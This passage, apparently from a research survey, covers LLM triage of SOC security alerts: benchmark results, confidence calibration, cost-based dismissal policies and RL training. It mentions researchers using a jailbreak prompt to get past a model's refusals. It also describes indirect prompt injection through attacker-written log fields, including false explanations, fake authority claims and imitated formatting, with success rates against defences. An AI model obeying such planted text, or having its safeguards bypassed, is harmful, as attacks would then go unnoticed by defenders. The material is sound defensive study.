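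Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 were attacks, and AIDA missed seven of them (3.1%). It raised false alarms on 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (1.2%). At NCSA's alert volume after automatic blocking, the same false alarm rate would give analysts about 160 false alarms a day. AIDA escalated 230 alerts in total, of which 218 were real attacks. It escalated such a high share of all alerts (18.4%) mainly because the sample contains so many attacks.

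AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert, compared with under $0.02 for the cheapest of the five approaches. At NCSA's alert volume, AIDA would cost roughly $1,500 a day and the cheapest approach $220.

AIDA also searched differently from the other approaches, averaging 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It always retrieved at least one record before deciding on an attack alert. At least one of its searches returned nothing in ten of the 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 or more for each of the others. It dismissed four of those ten alerts, which made up more than half of the attacks it missed.

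### Where the improvement came from

The debate between the roles is the most distinctive part of AIDA, but it did not reduce the number of missed attacks. All 31 times the Judge overturned the Strategist's verdict, it correctly dismissed a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. The later stages therefore cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but left the miss rate at 3.1%.

On 300 of the alerts, Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with some roles removed. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

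| Roles in use | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Differences of one or two missed alerts could easily be due to chance. Adding the Judge to the Strategist and Adversary produced a statistically significant improvement in the F1 score, but adding the Adversary to the other two did not. For a SOC that cares most about missed attacks, the Strategist alone performed about as well as the whole system and used less than a fifth of the tokens.

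The Strategist's instructions may partly explain why it did so much better than the five earlier approaches. They state that missing an attack is far worse than raising a false alarm, and they tell the Strategist to try other terms and time windows when a search finds little. They also warn that a lack of supporting events does not make an alert harmless, and that in scanning cases the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. The paper prints these instructions but not those for the other five approaches, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from wording. The Executor's labels for empty and failed searches may also have contributed.

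The warning about scanning applies closely to this benchmark, since scanning caused nearly all its attack alerts. The team had tuned the instructions on 170 separate alerts from the same simulated attack. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from web scanning but only one of the other five. It missed all three alerts from service scanning, in which an attacker checks which programs a machine is running, and one of the two from an attacker gaining higher privileges. Those five alerts are the main test's only results on attack activity other than web scanning, and they are far too few to estimate a miss rate. The test also counted misses per alert, so a missed alert doesn't necessarily mean that the whole attack went undetected.

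Results from a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, are somewhat reassuring. Attacks caused 20 of its 337 alerts (about 6%), and AIDA missed one of those 20, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22%. The logs came from the same family of simulated data sets, so the test does not show how well AIDA would work on another organisation's logs, or on activity that looks suspicious unless someone knows the local reason for it.

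Results also varied widely with the underlying model. On the 54 attack alerts, Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, missed four, the same as GPT-4.1. GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49. Gemma 4 31B missed none but raised 31 false alarms. The extra rounds did not make up for a weak model. They corrected seven of GPT-OSS's verdicts and made none wrong, but with Llama 3.1 8B they corrected 18 and turned 33 correct verdicts into wrong ones. A SOC that adopts AIDA's design therefore has to measure the miss rate with the model it will use.

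### Tests that seem to disagree

Other researchers have reported much better results. Jajodia and colleagues built SIABench and used it to test models on 100 alerts, half of them from attacks. GPT-5 classified 98 correctly, missing two attack alerts and raising no false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught all 50 attack alerts but raised four false alarms.

In SIABench, the model receives each alert with a recording of network traffic, cut to about 10,000 packets, and must decide whether the alert is real. It has to analyse the recording with command-line tools, but it doesn't have to work out which machine or time period to investigate. The main data set also keeps harmless and malicious traffic in separate recordings, so a model could often answer by checking whether the recording contains any attack. This is easier than judging one event among a company's ordinary activity.

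GPT-5 is also newer than GPT-4.1, and neither experiment separates the effect of the model from that of the supplied evidence. One result suggests that the evidence matters a good deal. GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and older than GPT-4.1, missed only 14% of the attack alerts in the same SIABench test. It also flagged 36% of the harmless alerts, so its low miss rate was partly due to flagging alerts more readily overall. The attacks also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

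Even at 98%, the miss rate could be substantial, because two misses in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. In a second set of 35 alerts, only five came from attacks, and all four models the team tested missed one of them.

Longer investigations were much harder. Jajodia and colleagues also gave models 25 confirmed incidents with 229 questions about what the attacker had done. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident correctly, but got every answer right in only eight incidents. One common cause was an early failure, such as not extracting a malicious file, that made later questions impossible to answer. Some weaker models also relied on the most obvious clue, for example by naming the address with the most traffic as the attacker. Both problems could easily arise in triage when a model has to find its own evidence.

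Some SIABench tasks triggered policy-violation errors with GPT-5, and the researchers completed those tasks using a jailbreak prompt, which is text written to get around a model's restrictions. A SOC shouldn't rely on jailbreaks for triage, so it needs to treat a refusal as a component failure and escalate the alert.

The study by Eilertsen and colleagues, at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, seems at first to show the opposite. The researchers gave four models an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", together with a summary of network events. None of the models ever called the attack malicious. The researchers then ran the same models in a fixed workflow. One model call chose from a list of prepared searches and could add its own, the next summarised the results, and the last gave a verdict or requested a second round. In this workflow, the models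 identified the attack in 81% to 100% of runs.

According to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, the structure around the model accounted for almost all the difference between useless and accurate output. The results look different when the verdicts are sorted by whether the alert would have been dismissed. The paper describes the first set of verdicts on the attack as benign, but its results show that most were "uncertain", and a SOC would normally escalate an alert with that verdict.

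| Model | Attack runs dismissed, no workflow | Attack runs dismissed, workflow | Harmless runs dismissed, no workflow | Harmless runs dismissed, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 0% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 4% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 3% | 63% | 85% |

The workflow helped Claude 3 Haiku mainly by providing enough evidence to dismiss harmless alerts. Gemma had called every run benign, so its perfect score on harmless runs did not show that it could distinguish them from attacks. GPT-5-mini identified every attack in the workflow but gave an uncertain verdict on every harmless run, so using it to decide alerts would have saved analysts no work.

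The models without the workflow also had no access to some of the most important evidence, because the summary covered only network events. The attacker's attempts to guess a password had left 286 failed logins in the server's text logs. The workflow required a keyword search of those logs and suggested words such as "failure", so its designers had in effect already chosen a good place to look. The percentages come from 100 repeats of one attack and one harmless period, so they measure consistency on a single case and can't be used to estimate how often the models miss attacks in general.

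These results differ partly because the models got their evidence in different ways. In the Oslo tests, models did badly when they could not search and well when the researchers directed the search. They also did well in SIABench, where the evidence came with the alert. They missed the most in ALERT-BENCH, where they had to decide for themselves what to look for. Direct-Prompt is not equivalent to the Oslo test without a workflow, because it could make three searches. For most SOCs, ALERT-BENCH is the closest match to real triage. But when an alert type always needs the same records, a SOC can follow the Oslo approach and have software fetch them every time.

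### Trusting a tool's assurances

The model also needs to question the records it finds. SOC tools often attach their own conclusions to an alert, for example that a file is clean or that an address belongs to an approved scanner. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied how models treat such claims in the related task of checking program code for security flaws.

One experiment gave models C and C++ functions with notes from an analysis tool, some of them deliberately false. The false notes were either false assurances, which described a missing safety check as present, or false alarms, which described an existing check as missing. The experiment compared each kind with true notes about the same operations, using 11 model configurations from four vendors.

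False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that the models detected by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Models tended to look for a check and find it when told that it was missing, but more often repeated the claim without verifying it when told that the check was present.

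When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Most of the problem was therefore that the model did not check the claims unless asked. The pattern varied between models, and one that flagged nearly every function as unsafe was hardly affected by either kind of note.

An empty search result could have a similar effect, since the model may treat it as confirmation that nothing happened and stop looking. This is an inference, because the study involved no security alerts. Testing a claim may be harder in triage, because the model usually has to run another search, whereas the code auditors had the whole function in front of them.

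One attempt to fix the problem reworded the assurances as claims to verify, which raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose the wording. On new functions, the gain was only 7 points and was not statistically significant. This is relevant to AIDA's carefully worded instructions, because a SOC that improves its prompt on one set of alerts will probably see a smaller gain on other alerts.

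A separate verification step worked better. One model call checked each claim against the code, and a second call made the decision using a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. Another model's accuracy rose by 6 points, which could have been chance. The method doubles the number of model calls.

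AIDA's Adversary does part of this when it checks whether the records support the Strategist's claims. But it can't run searches, so it can't discover that a record is wrong. To apply the same method to triage, the verification step would need its own access to the logs. It could then check, for example, whether an address that a tool lists as an approved scanner has been behaving like one.

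## Limiting which alerts the model may dismiss

However well a model investigates, it will sometimes dismiss a real attack. A SOC can limit the damage with a fixed policy, a set of rules outside the model that specify which alerts the model may dismiss and which must go to an analyst. To write the policy, the SOC has to work out how likely an attack must be before a review is worth an analyst's time.

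### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, q the chance that a reviewer would recognise the attack, M the cost of a missed attack and r the cost of a review. Dismissing the alert costs pM on average. Reviewing it costs r, plus p(1 − q)M for the attacks that the reviewer also misses. Dismissal is cheaper when

pM < r + p(1 − q)M, which simplifies to p·q·M < r.

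Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $20, a missed attack costs $200,000 and reviewers catch 80% of attacks. The model may then dismiss an alert only if p, the probability that it is a real attack, is below $20 ÷ (0.8 × $200,000) = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

The limit depends on M, so a fixed policy should set a separate limit for each type of alert. The limit is one in 80 if missed adware costs $2,000, and one in 80,000 if a missed theft of an administrator password costs $2 million. M is also the hardest value to estimate. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's 2024 figure of $4.88 million for the average data breach, but many missed alerts never lead to a breach. An M of $200,000 corresponds to about a 4% chance that a missed alert leads to an average breach.

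The rule also works for groups of alerts. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the careful system dismissed 9,200, four of which came from attacks. That is a fraction of 0.00043, more than three times the limit. Reviewing all 9,200 would cost $184,000 and prevent about $640,000 of losses, so the SOC shouldn't let the system dismiss the whole group. If attacks were as rare as at NCSA, the same miss rate would mean that only about 0.00002 of the dismissed alerts came from attacks. The same reviews would then prevent only about $32,000 of losses, so a SOC with that attack rate could let the same system dismiss the whole group.

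At NCSA, attacks caused 0.01% of all alerts, which is below the limit of 0.0125%. A $20 review is therefore a poor use of money when nothing sets an alert apart from the average. Applying the average to every alert would let the centre dismiss them all unread, even though the probability of an attack varies widely between alerts. A database server that suddenly scans 250 outside machines, for example, is far more likely to be under attack than one that reports a logging failure. A model's search costs cents, and its main value is in finding the alerts whose probability is well above the limit.

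M also depends on what happens to the attack's other alerts. Dismissing one of the 1,101 alerts from NCSA's database break-in would have done almost no harm, because analysts had all the others. The full M applies when the model dismisses an attack's last remaining alert, because the attack then becomes a lost case.

### Gates at 0.7 and 0.9

A simpler approach is to dismiss an alert whenever the model calls it harmless with enough confidence. Canale (2026) tested this approach in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using confidence thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares both thresholds with the cost rule, assuming that the model's stated confidence is accurate.

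| Confidence that the alert is harmless | Chance of an attack | Expected saving from a $20 review | Highest M at which dismissal is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | $48,000 | $83 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $16,000 | $250 |
| 0.999875 | 0.000125 | $20 | $200,000 |

An alert that only just passes the 0.9 gate is 800 times more likely to be an attack than the cost rule allows. Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, makes the same point by treating every threshold as a statement about costs. If a false alarm costs c_FP and a missed attack costs c_FN, a system should escalate when

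p ≥ c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN).

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors cost the same. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.091. In the example above, the ratio is 8,000 to one after allowing for the attacks that reviewers miss, and the formula again gives a threshold of 0.000125.

A gate is a minimum, so most alerts that pass it may be much safer to dismiss than the table suggests. Where attacks are as rare as at NCSA, alerts with a stated confidence of 0.9 could easily be harmless more than 99.9% of the time. The SOC therefore can't put the model's stated confidence directly into the cost rule. It first has to check what share of alerts at each confidence level came from attacks. This is hard at such low rates, because reviewers would need to check about 24,000 dismissals without finding an attack to show with 95% confidence that a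 share is below 0.000125.

### How informative stated confidence is

A useful confidence score must be well calibrated and must separate right answers from wrong ones. A SOC can correct poor calibration with past data, but that correction can't make the score separate right answers from wrong ones if it doesn't already.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) shows, on a related task, that a model's confidence can match its overall accuracy without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Four language models, each with and without examples, sorted 1,000 IT support tickets into eight categories. With examples, GPT-4o-mini gave a confidence of 1.000 on every ticket and was right on 45.9% of them. Gupta then used separate tickets to correct each model's scores. This lowered GPT-4o-mini's confidence to 0.480, close to its accuracy. But every ticket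 still had the same score, so a threshold could only accept all of them or none.

Gupta assumed that a wrong automatic decision cost five times as much as a human one, which makes automation worthwhile only at a confidence of 0.80 or more. After correction, seven of the eight set-ups sent every ticket to a person, and the eighth handled 19 of the 1,000 itself. This was right, because none was more than 48% accurate. A much simpler statistical classifier, trained on 33,486 labelled tickets, had usable confidence scores, and applying a threshold to them cut its wrong decisions from 15.3% to 3.5% of tickets and its total cost by 38%. The language models were small or fairly old and had no definitions of the categories, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current models could do.

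Newer models' stated confidence still seems unreliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

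Better prompt wording is unlikely to be enough. Tsegai and colleagues told AIDA's Judge to reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts with direct evidence, alongside its stricter standard for dismissals. This may improve verdicts, but a SOC would still need to measure how often verdicts at 0.8 are correct.

Other signals look more promising. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* notes that the spread of a model's word probabilities separates right from wrong answers considerably better than its stated confidence. Gupta found that agreement among the eight language-model set-ups was also somewhat informative, scoring between 0.59 and 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These scores are still far below what a limit of one in 8,000 would require.

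### Abstention and its guarantees

Abstention means that the model leaves an alert undecided and passes it to an analyst. A stricter threshold for deciding usually makes the model's verdicts more accurate but fewer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) measured this trade-off on hospital records. With no threshold, the system was right in 34.8% of cases. At a threshold of 0.6, it decided 8% of cases and was right in 86% of those. At 0.95, it decided 0.9% of cases and was right in 98.6% of those.

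The quality of the confidence score determines how much work a threshold saves. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) found that at a required accuracy of 95%, almost no cases could be settled using a language model's own probability, but 42% could be settled using a calibrated score.

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) used one called conformal risk control to label attack alerts with the technique behind them. On alerts whose correct labels are known, the system measures how well each correct label fits the model's output. It then sets a cut-off that, say, 95% of the correct labels pass. For a new alert, it lists every label that passes the cut-off. If there is exactly one, the system assigns it, and otherwise an analyst decides. The chance that the system assigns a wrong label is at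 most about 5%.

Li points out that a system can meet this guarantee by never deciding anything. The guaranteed risk is

R = A × Q,

where A is the share of alerts the system decides and Q is its error rate on those alerts. A system that decides 5% of alerts and gets every one wrong still has a risk of only 5%. Li therefore also requires a minimum value of A. If the system must decide at least half of all alerts, a 5% limit on R means that at most 10% of its decisions can be wrong.

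A guarantee about dismissals is useful only if it limits the miss rate, the share of attacks that the system dismisses. Suppose a vendor instead guarantees that wrongly dismissed attacks will make up at most 1% of all alerts. At NCSA, where attacks are no more than 1% of alerts, a system could meet that guarantee by dismissing everything. Limiting the miss rate means calibrating the system on attack alerts alone.

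The guarantee also depends on new alerts resembling the ones used for calibration, and attackers have good reason to make them differ. Santillana tested a small neural network and several conventional classifiers on network traffic from later days, which included a kind of attack absent from the training data. Average calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.40 for every method. The network could still rank attacks above harmless traffic to some extent, but its probabilities were no longer usable. A threshold set on one data set also worked poorly on another. Santillana did not test language models, but their thresholds rely on past data in the same way.

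### Counting lost cases

Canale's study, dated November 2026, measures what happens to whole attacks when a model triages the alerts they trigger. It is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from a simulated 200-person company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulation produces about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources and includes 26 types of attack, as well as harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

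Detection rules and behavioural checks turn these events into signals. Software then combines the signals about each person, device or service into a risk score between 0 and 1. A new signal with weight w changes the score r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each give a risk of 0.75, and four give 0.94. The software gives less weight to rules that fire often. When the risk is high enough, the software raises an alert. The model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some background on the person or service.

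In the first test, the two-day simulation included 73 attacks after the warm-up period. The detection software raised alerts for 39 of them. For 59 alerts, the model's input included events from an attack. The model dismissed an alert if it classified the alert as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7.

| Set-up | False alarms a day | Attack alerts dismissed (of 59) | Lost cases (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
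| No model | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with the stricter gate | 7.3 | 17 | 11 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 (31%) |

Both models reduced analysts' workload by removing about 90% of the false alarms, but they also hid between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks. No answer cited an event that was missing from the model's input, so invented evidence did not cause these losses. When Canale repeated the triage at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, none of the 169 verdicts changed. The models therefore seem to misjudge the same alerts consistently, and running them several times would not have caught the errors.

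The stricter gate allowed a dismissal only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk was below 0.9. It blocked 14 of flash-lite's 31 dismissals of attack alerts (45%). But it recovered only six of the 17 lost cases (35%), because some of those 14 alerts came from attacks that analysts could already see.

Half of the gate depended on the models' stated confidence, which was not very informative. Canale measured that confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what actually happened. Gemini 4 scored 0.18, and flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as a model that always answers 50%.

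### Rules that apply before the model

Canale then built a complete pipeline in which the fixed policy comes first:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its container, go straight to analysts.
2. Any other alert with a risk of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. The model triages the rest, and can dismiss an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9.

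When one person or service becomes suspicious, the pipeline assigns a higher risk to others linked to it, so a single attack tends to produce several alerts.

Canale ran the pipeline with Gemini 4 on three simulated two-day periods, or worlds, and then on three fresh ones after fixing the design. The rules had been tuned on 16 of the attack types. Canale wrote the other ten afterwards to test the pipeline on unfamiliar attacks.

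| Result | First three worlds | Three fresh worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Detected before the model | 127 (61%) | 128 (59%) |
| Lost cases caused by the model | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms a day, before and after the model | 17.8 → 5.8 | 20.0 → 5.8 |
| Detected, familiar attack types | 113 of 128 (88%) | 112 of 133 (84%) |
| Detected, held-out attack types | 14 of 81 (17%) | 16 of 83 (19%) |

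In the first three worlds, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 depended on its verdict, and it lost none of them. Losing none of 25 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 11%, so the four losses in the fresh worlds are not surprising. Canale accepts that the perfect result was due to those worlds rather than the pipeline.

The model dismissed 109 (28%) of the 395 alerts that showed it attack events. It still avoided losses because every attack in those dismissed alerts had at least one other alert that reached an analyst.

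It is therefore unclear how much the fixed policy helped. Canale removed parts of the design one at a time. Without the confidence and risk limits, Gemini 4 would have lost four of the 127 detected attacks, and analysts would have seen 2.5 fewer false alarms a day. The way the software combined signals mattered much more. In one world, the same model kept 37% of all attacks when each person or service had a separate score, and 67% when risk spread between linked people and services. False alarms were 3.3 a day in both cases. Spreading risk also made more work for analysts, who opened 4.3 case files per detected attack instead of 2.2.

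The policy matters more with a weaker model. Canale replaced Gemini 4 with a small model trained on the simulation's own alerts. The small model missed 15 of the 25 attacks it was given. It stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so the confidence limit never stopped it from dismissing an alert. The policy does not depend on the model's confidence. It kept the other 102 attacks from reaching the model, so the model could not miss them.

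Limiting dismissals cannot help with an attack that never raises an alert. The pipeline detected 88% of familiar attacks in the first three worlds but only 17% of the held-out types, and Gemini 4 changed neither figure. Two of the four cases it lost in the fresh worlds also involved held-out types. Canale also suggests blocking automatic dismissal when an alert contains signals absent from the model's training history, but does not test this rule.

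The simulated worlds also had about 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people, whereas NCSA found three attacks in 578 days. In the first three worlds, 82% of the alerts that reached the model contained attack events. A model that receives almost only harmless alerts might behave differently, and its rare mistakes would be much harder to find.

Canale's detection methods did far worse on real logs than in simulation. On 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they found the activity of a hired attack team only once while staying within 100 false alarms a day. On logs from a US defence research programme, one method detected all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false alarms a day, and no method detected any of them while staying within ten a day. These data sets lack much of what the simulation provides, such as linked records from many systems. The tests also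 covered only detection, so Canale's figures for lost cases come only from simulated alerts.

### A reward that favoured dismissal

A SOC can also train its own triage model, and Canale's experiments show how the training can undermine the policy. Canale took Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and first trained it on alerts with known answers. The next step was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Leaving aside smaller terms for citing the right events, the scores were:

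| Verdict | Attack alert | Harmless alert | Average score if the chance of an attack is p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5p − 0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5p |
| Benign (dismissed) | −1 | +1 | 1 − 2p |

Dismissal scores better than review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, that is, when p is below 0.4. A model that maximised its score would therefore dismiss an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, even though dismissing an attack earns the worst score. That probability is more than 3,000 times the limit from the cost rule. To match the limit, the penalty for dismissing an attack would have to be about 8,000 instead of 1.

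Canale trained the model without the ten newer attack types and tested it on 170 alerts from familiar types and 83 from unseen types.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts dismissed | Unseen attack alerts dismissed | Harmless alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers, one pass | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Known answers, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (3 runs) | 14–34% | 57–86% | 94–99% |
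| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model (1 run) | 17% | 71% | 95% |
| The same, with a penalty of 5 for dismissing an attack (2 runs) | 14–18% | 43–70% | 96% |

All six reinforcement learning runs increased dismissals of unseen attack types. Canale hypothesizes that the scores caused this, since the model's estimate of p is probably lowest for unseen attacks. The trained models stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so there was no way to read their estimates of p.

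If the hypothesis is right, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 should have helped, because dismissal then has the higher expected score only when p is below 0.15. Dismissals of unseen attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 67% to 70% in the other. The training method may explain the mixed result. It compares eight answers to the same alert and rescales their scores within that group. If the model refers an attack for review in seven answers and dismisses it in one, the dismissal gets the same rescaled score whether the penalty is 1 or 5. A larger penalty changes the rescaled scores only in groups with at least three different scores.

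Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run contained any difference for the model to learn from. One attack type, the use of emergency access without an emergency, accounted for 56 of the 83 unseen alerts. In a separate run that included all attack types, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful dismissals from 27% to 16%. The evidence is therefore good that this training made this model dismiss more unseen attacks, but weak on why it did so and on whether other models would do the same.

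The constant confidence of 0.9 is easier to explain, because the known answers in the first stage of training all carried that value. Canale recommends leaving confidence out of the training answers and calculating it separately, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, calibrated on alerts it has not seen. The study did not test this either. A SOC that trains its own model should at least test it on attack types left out of the training data, and repeat the training several times before trusting the result.

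### Permission to read and permission to act

A fixed policy should also cover the model's tools. A tool that only searches logs cannot damage the network, but tools that make changes can, and a mistake with some of them would go unnoticed much longer than with others.

| Permission | Result of a mistake | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs and alerts | The model bases its verdict on the wrong evidence | Nobody, unless someone reviews the verdict |
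| Dismiss an alert | An attack may stay hidden | Nobody, unless someone reviews the dismissal |
| Add a rule that suppresses similar alerts | Later attacks may stay hidden too | Nobody, and the mistake repeats |
| Isolate a machine or lock an account | Someone cannot work, or a service stops | The people affected, usually quickly |

The SOC can enforce these differences by giving the model separate credentials for each permission. A triage model needs to search logs and perhaps dismiss certain types of alert, but it doesn't need to edit detection rules. Ndichu and colleagues recommend an audit of tool permissions as one of the tests for generative tools in a SOC.

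In Canale's first test, the models kept more attacks when they could look up recent events for any person or device. Flash-lite kept 47% of all attacks instead of 30%, and Gemini 4 kept 41% instead of 37%. But false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day for flash-lite and from 3.3 to 9.3 for Gemini 4, and the number of model calls increased by 80%. This may be a good trade for a SOC worried about missed attacks, especially as the searches were read-only.

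In another simulation, the system automatically isolated a person or machine if the model called an alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It dismissed alerts that the model called benign and sent the rest for human review. The system contained 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, and people reviewed six alerts a day. When simulated analysts reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks after a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. Acting automatically was faster but contained far fewer attacks, probably in large part because the model had dismissed the others.

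The automatic system took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity. In one case it isolated an engineer who was dealing with an outage. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced the total to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them against harmless activity.

A version of the cost rule applies here too. Let B be the loss that the SOC avoids by acting at once instead of waiting for an analyst, and H the harm from acting against someone innocent. Acting automatically is worthwhile when

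p·B > (1 − p)·H, or p > H ÷ (B + H).

If B is $20,000 and H is $5,000, p must be above 0.2. A model can meet that threshold much more easily than a threshold of one in 8,000. People affected by a mistake will usually complain, so the SOC can measure how often mistakes happen.

However, the share of wrongful actions, two in 16, is low only because the simulation had so many attacks. In a company with one attack a month, harmless activity would probably still trigger about two wrongful actions a day, or 60 for every real attack. Canale recommends automatic action only in the few cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm. Ending a login session might qualify, since the user can log in again, but isolating a production server should wait for an analyst.

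## When the evidence contains text written by the attacker

Logs record what people send to a computer, so they can contain text chosen by an attacker. A web server stores the page address a visitor requested and the name the visitor's program gave for itself. A login service stores the user name someone tried, even if no such user exists. An attacker can write a sentence into any of these fields, and the SIEM will keep it. When the model investigates the alert, it reads that sentence alongside its own instructions.

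Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, which means planting text in material that a model will later read. Usually the attacker has to put the text somewhere and hope that the model retrieves it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that delivery takes no extra effort in a SOC, because the defender logs attacks by design. One request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it. Better logging doesn't help, since a good log records such text accurately, as *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes. Deleting the text would also delete evidence, because the attacker's command line often reveals the attack.

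### Instructions and false explanations

Some attackers disguise planted text as an instruction. They may tell the model to judge the activity harmless, or imitate the formatting that marks the end of a log. Others give a false but ordinary reason for the activity, such as planned maintenance, without addressing the model.

The usual defence is to tell the model to treat every field as data and never as an instruction. This can stop text that poses as an instruction, because the model then treats an order in a field only as evidence that someone wrote it. But it can't stop a false explanation, which is data the model is supposed to weigh. Many harmless alerts contain true explanations of the same kind, so a model that discounted them all would escalate much of the queue. A false claim that a senior analyst has approved the activity could work in either way, since the model could follow it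 as an instruction or accept it as fact.

Canale tested both kinds of text on models that had this defence in their prompt. Fixed text that posed as an instruction made Gemini 3.1 flash-lite dismiss one attack and made Gemini 4 dismiss none. An attacker that wrote explanations, saw each verdict and tried again succeeded much more often. Within eight tries, flash-lite dismissed 56% of the 27 attacks it had caught without planted text, or 30% when the fixed policy's confidence and risk limits were applied. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% of its 24 within four tries, or 8% with the limits.

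A real attacker would rarely see the verdicts, but could practise on another model. When Canale reused the text from these tests on a small model trained for triage, it dismissed 11 of 34 attacks, up from 5. However, Flash-lite called the activity malicious in 85% of the attempts and Gemini 4 in 81%, so an attacker who keeps trying risks attracting attention.

### How often planted text works

In a May 2026 study, Pandey and Bhujang compared several defences on the same logs. They generated logs of common attacks and planted text in one field of each. Four kinds of text, four levels of defence and three tasks gave 48 conditions, each with 120 attack logs. They tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the results reflect older technology. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded, averaged over the four kinds.

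| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommended actions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Fields tagged as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Tags and a fixed list of answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

These averages understate the risk because two of the four kinds of text, plain orders to ignore earlier instructions and text disguised as encoded data, never changed a label. An attacker would choose one of the other two, false claims of authority or imitated formatting. The average success rate for those two fell from about 50% without defences to about 24% with the strongest.

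Adding a defence sometimes made the model more likely to mislabel attacks. Without defences, false claims of authority led the model to label 68% of attack logs harmless. Tagging the fields reduced this to 15%. Also requiring the model to choose from a fixed list of labels, which doesn't change how it interprets the claim, raised the rate to 33%.

Other studies report very different rates. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found that planted text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average against three production models without defences. Filters, stricter prompts and output checks together reduced this to 8.4%. Some of the planted text aimed to cause false alarms or leak information, so these figures don't measure wrong dismissals alone. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports a rate of 16.1% over 2,250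 runs with five open models that summarised security logs. The rate depends on the text, the task and the model, so a SOC has to measure its own.

### Marking the origin of each field

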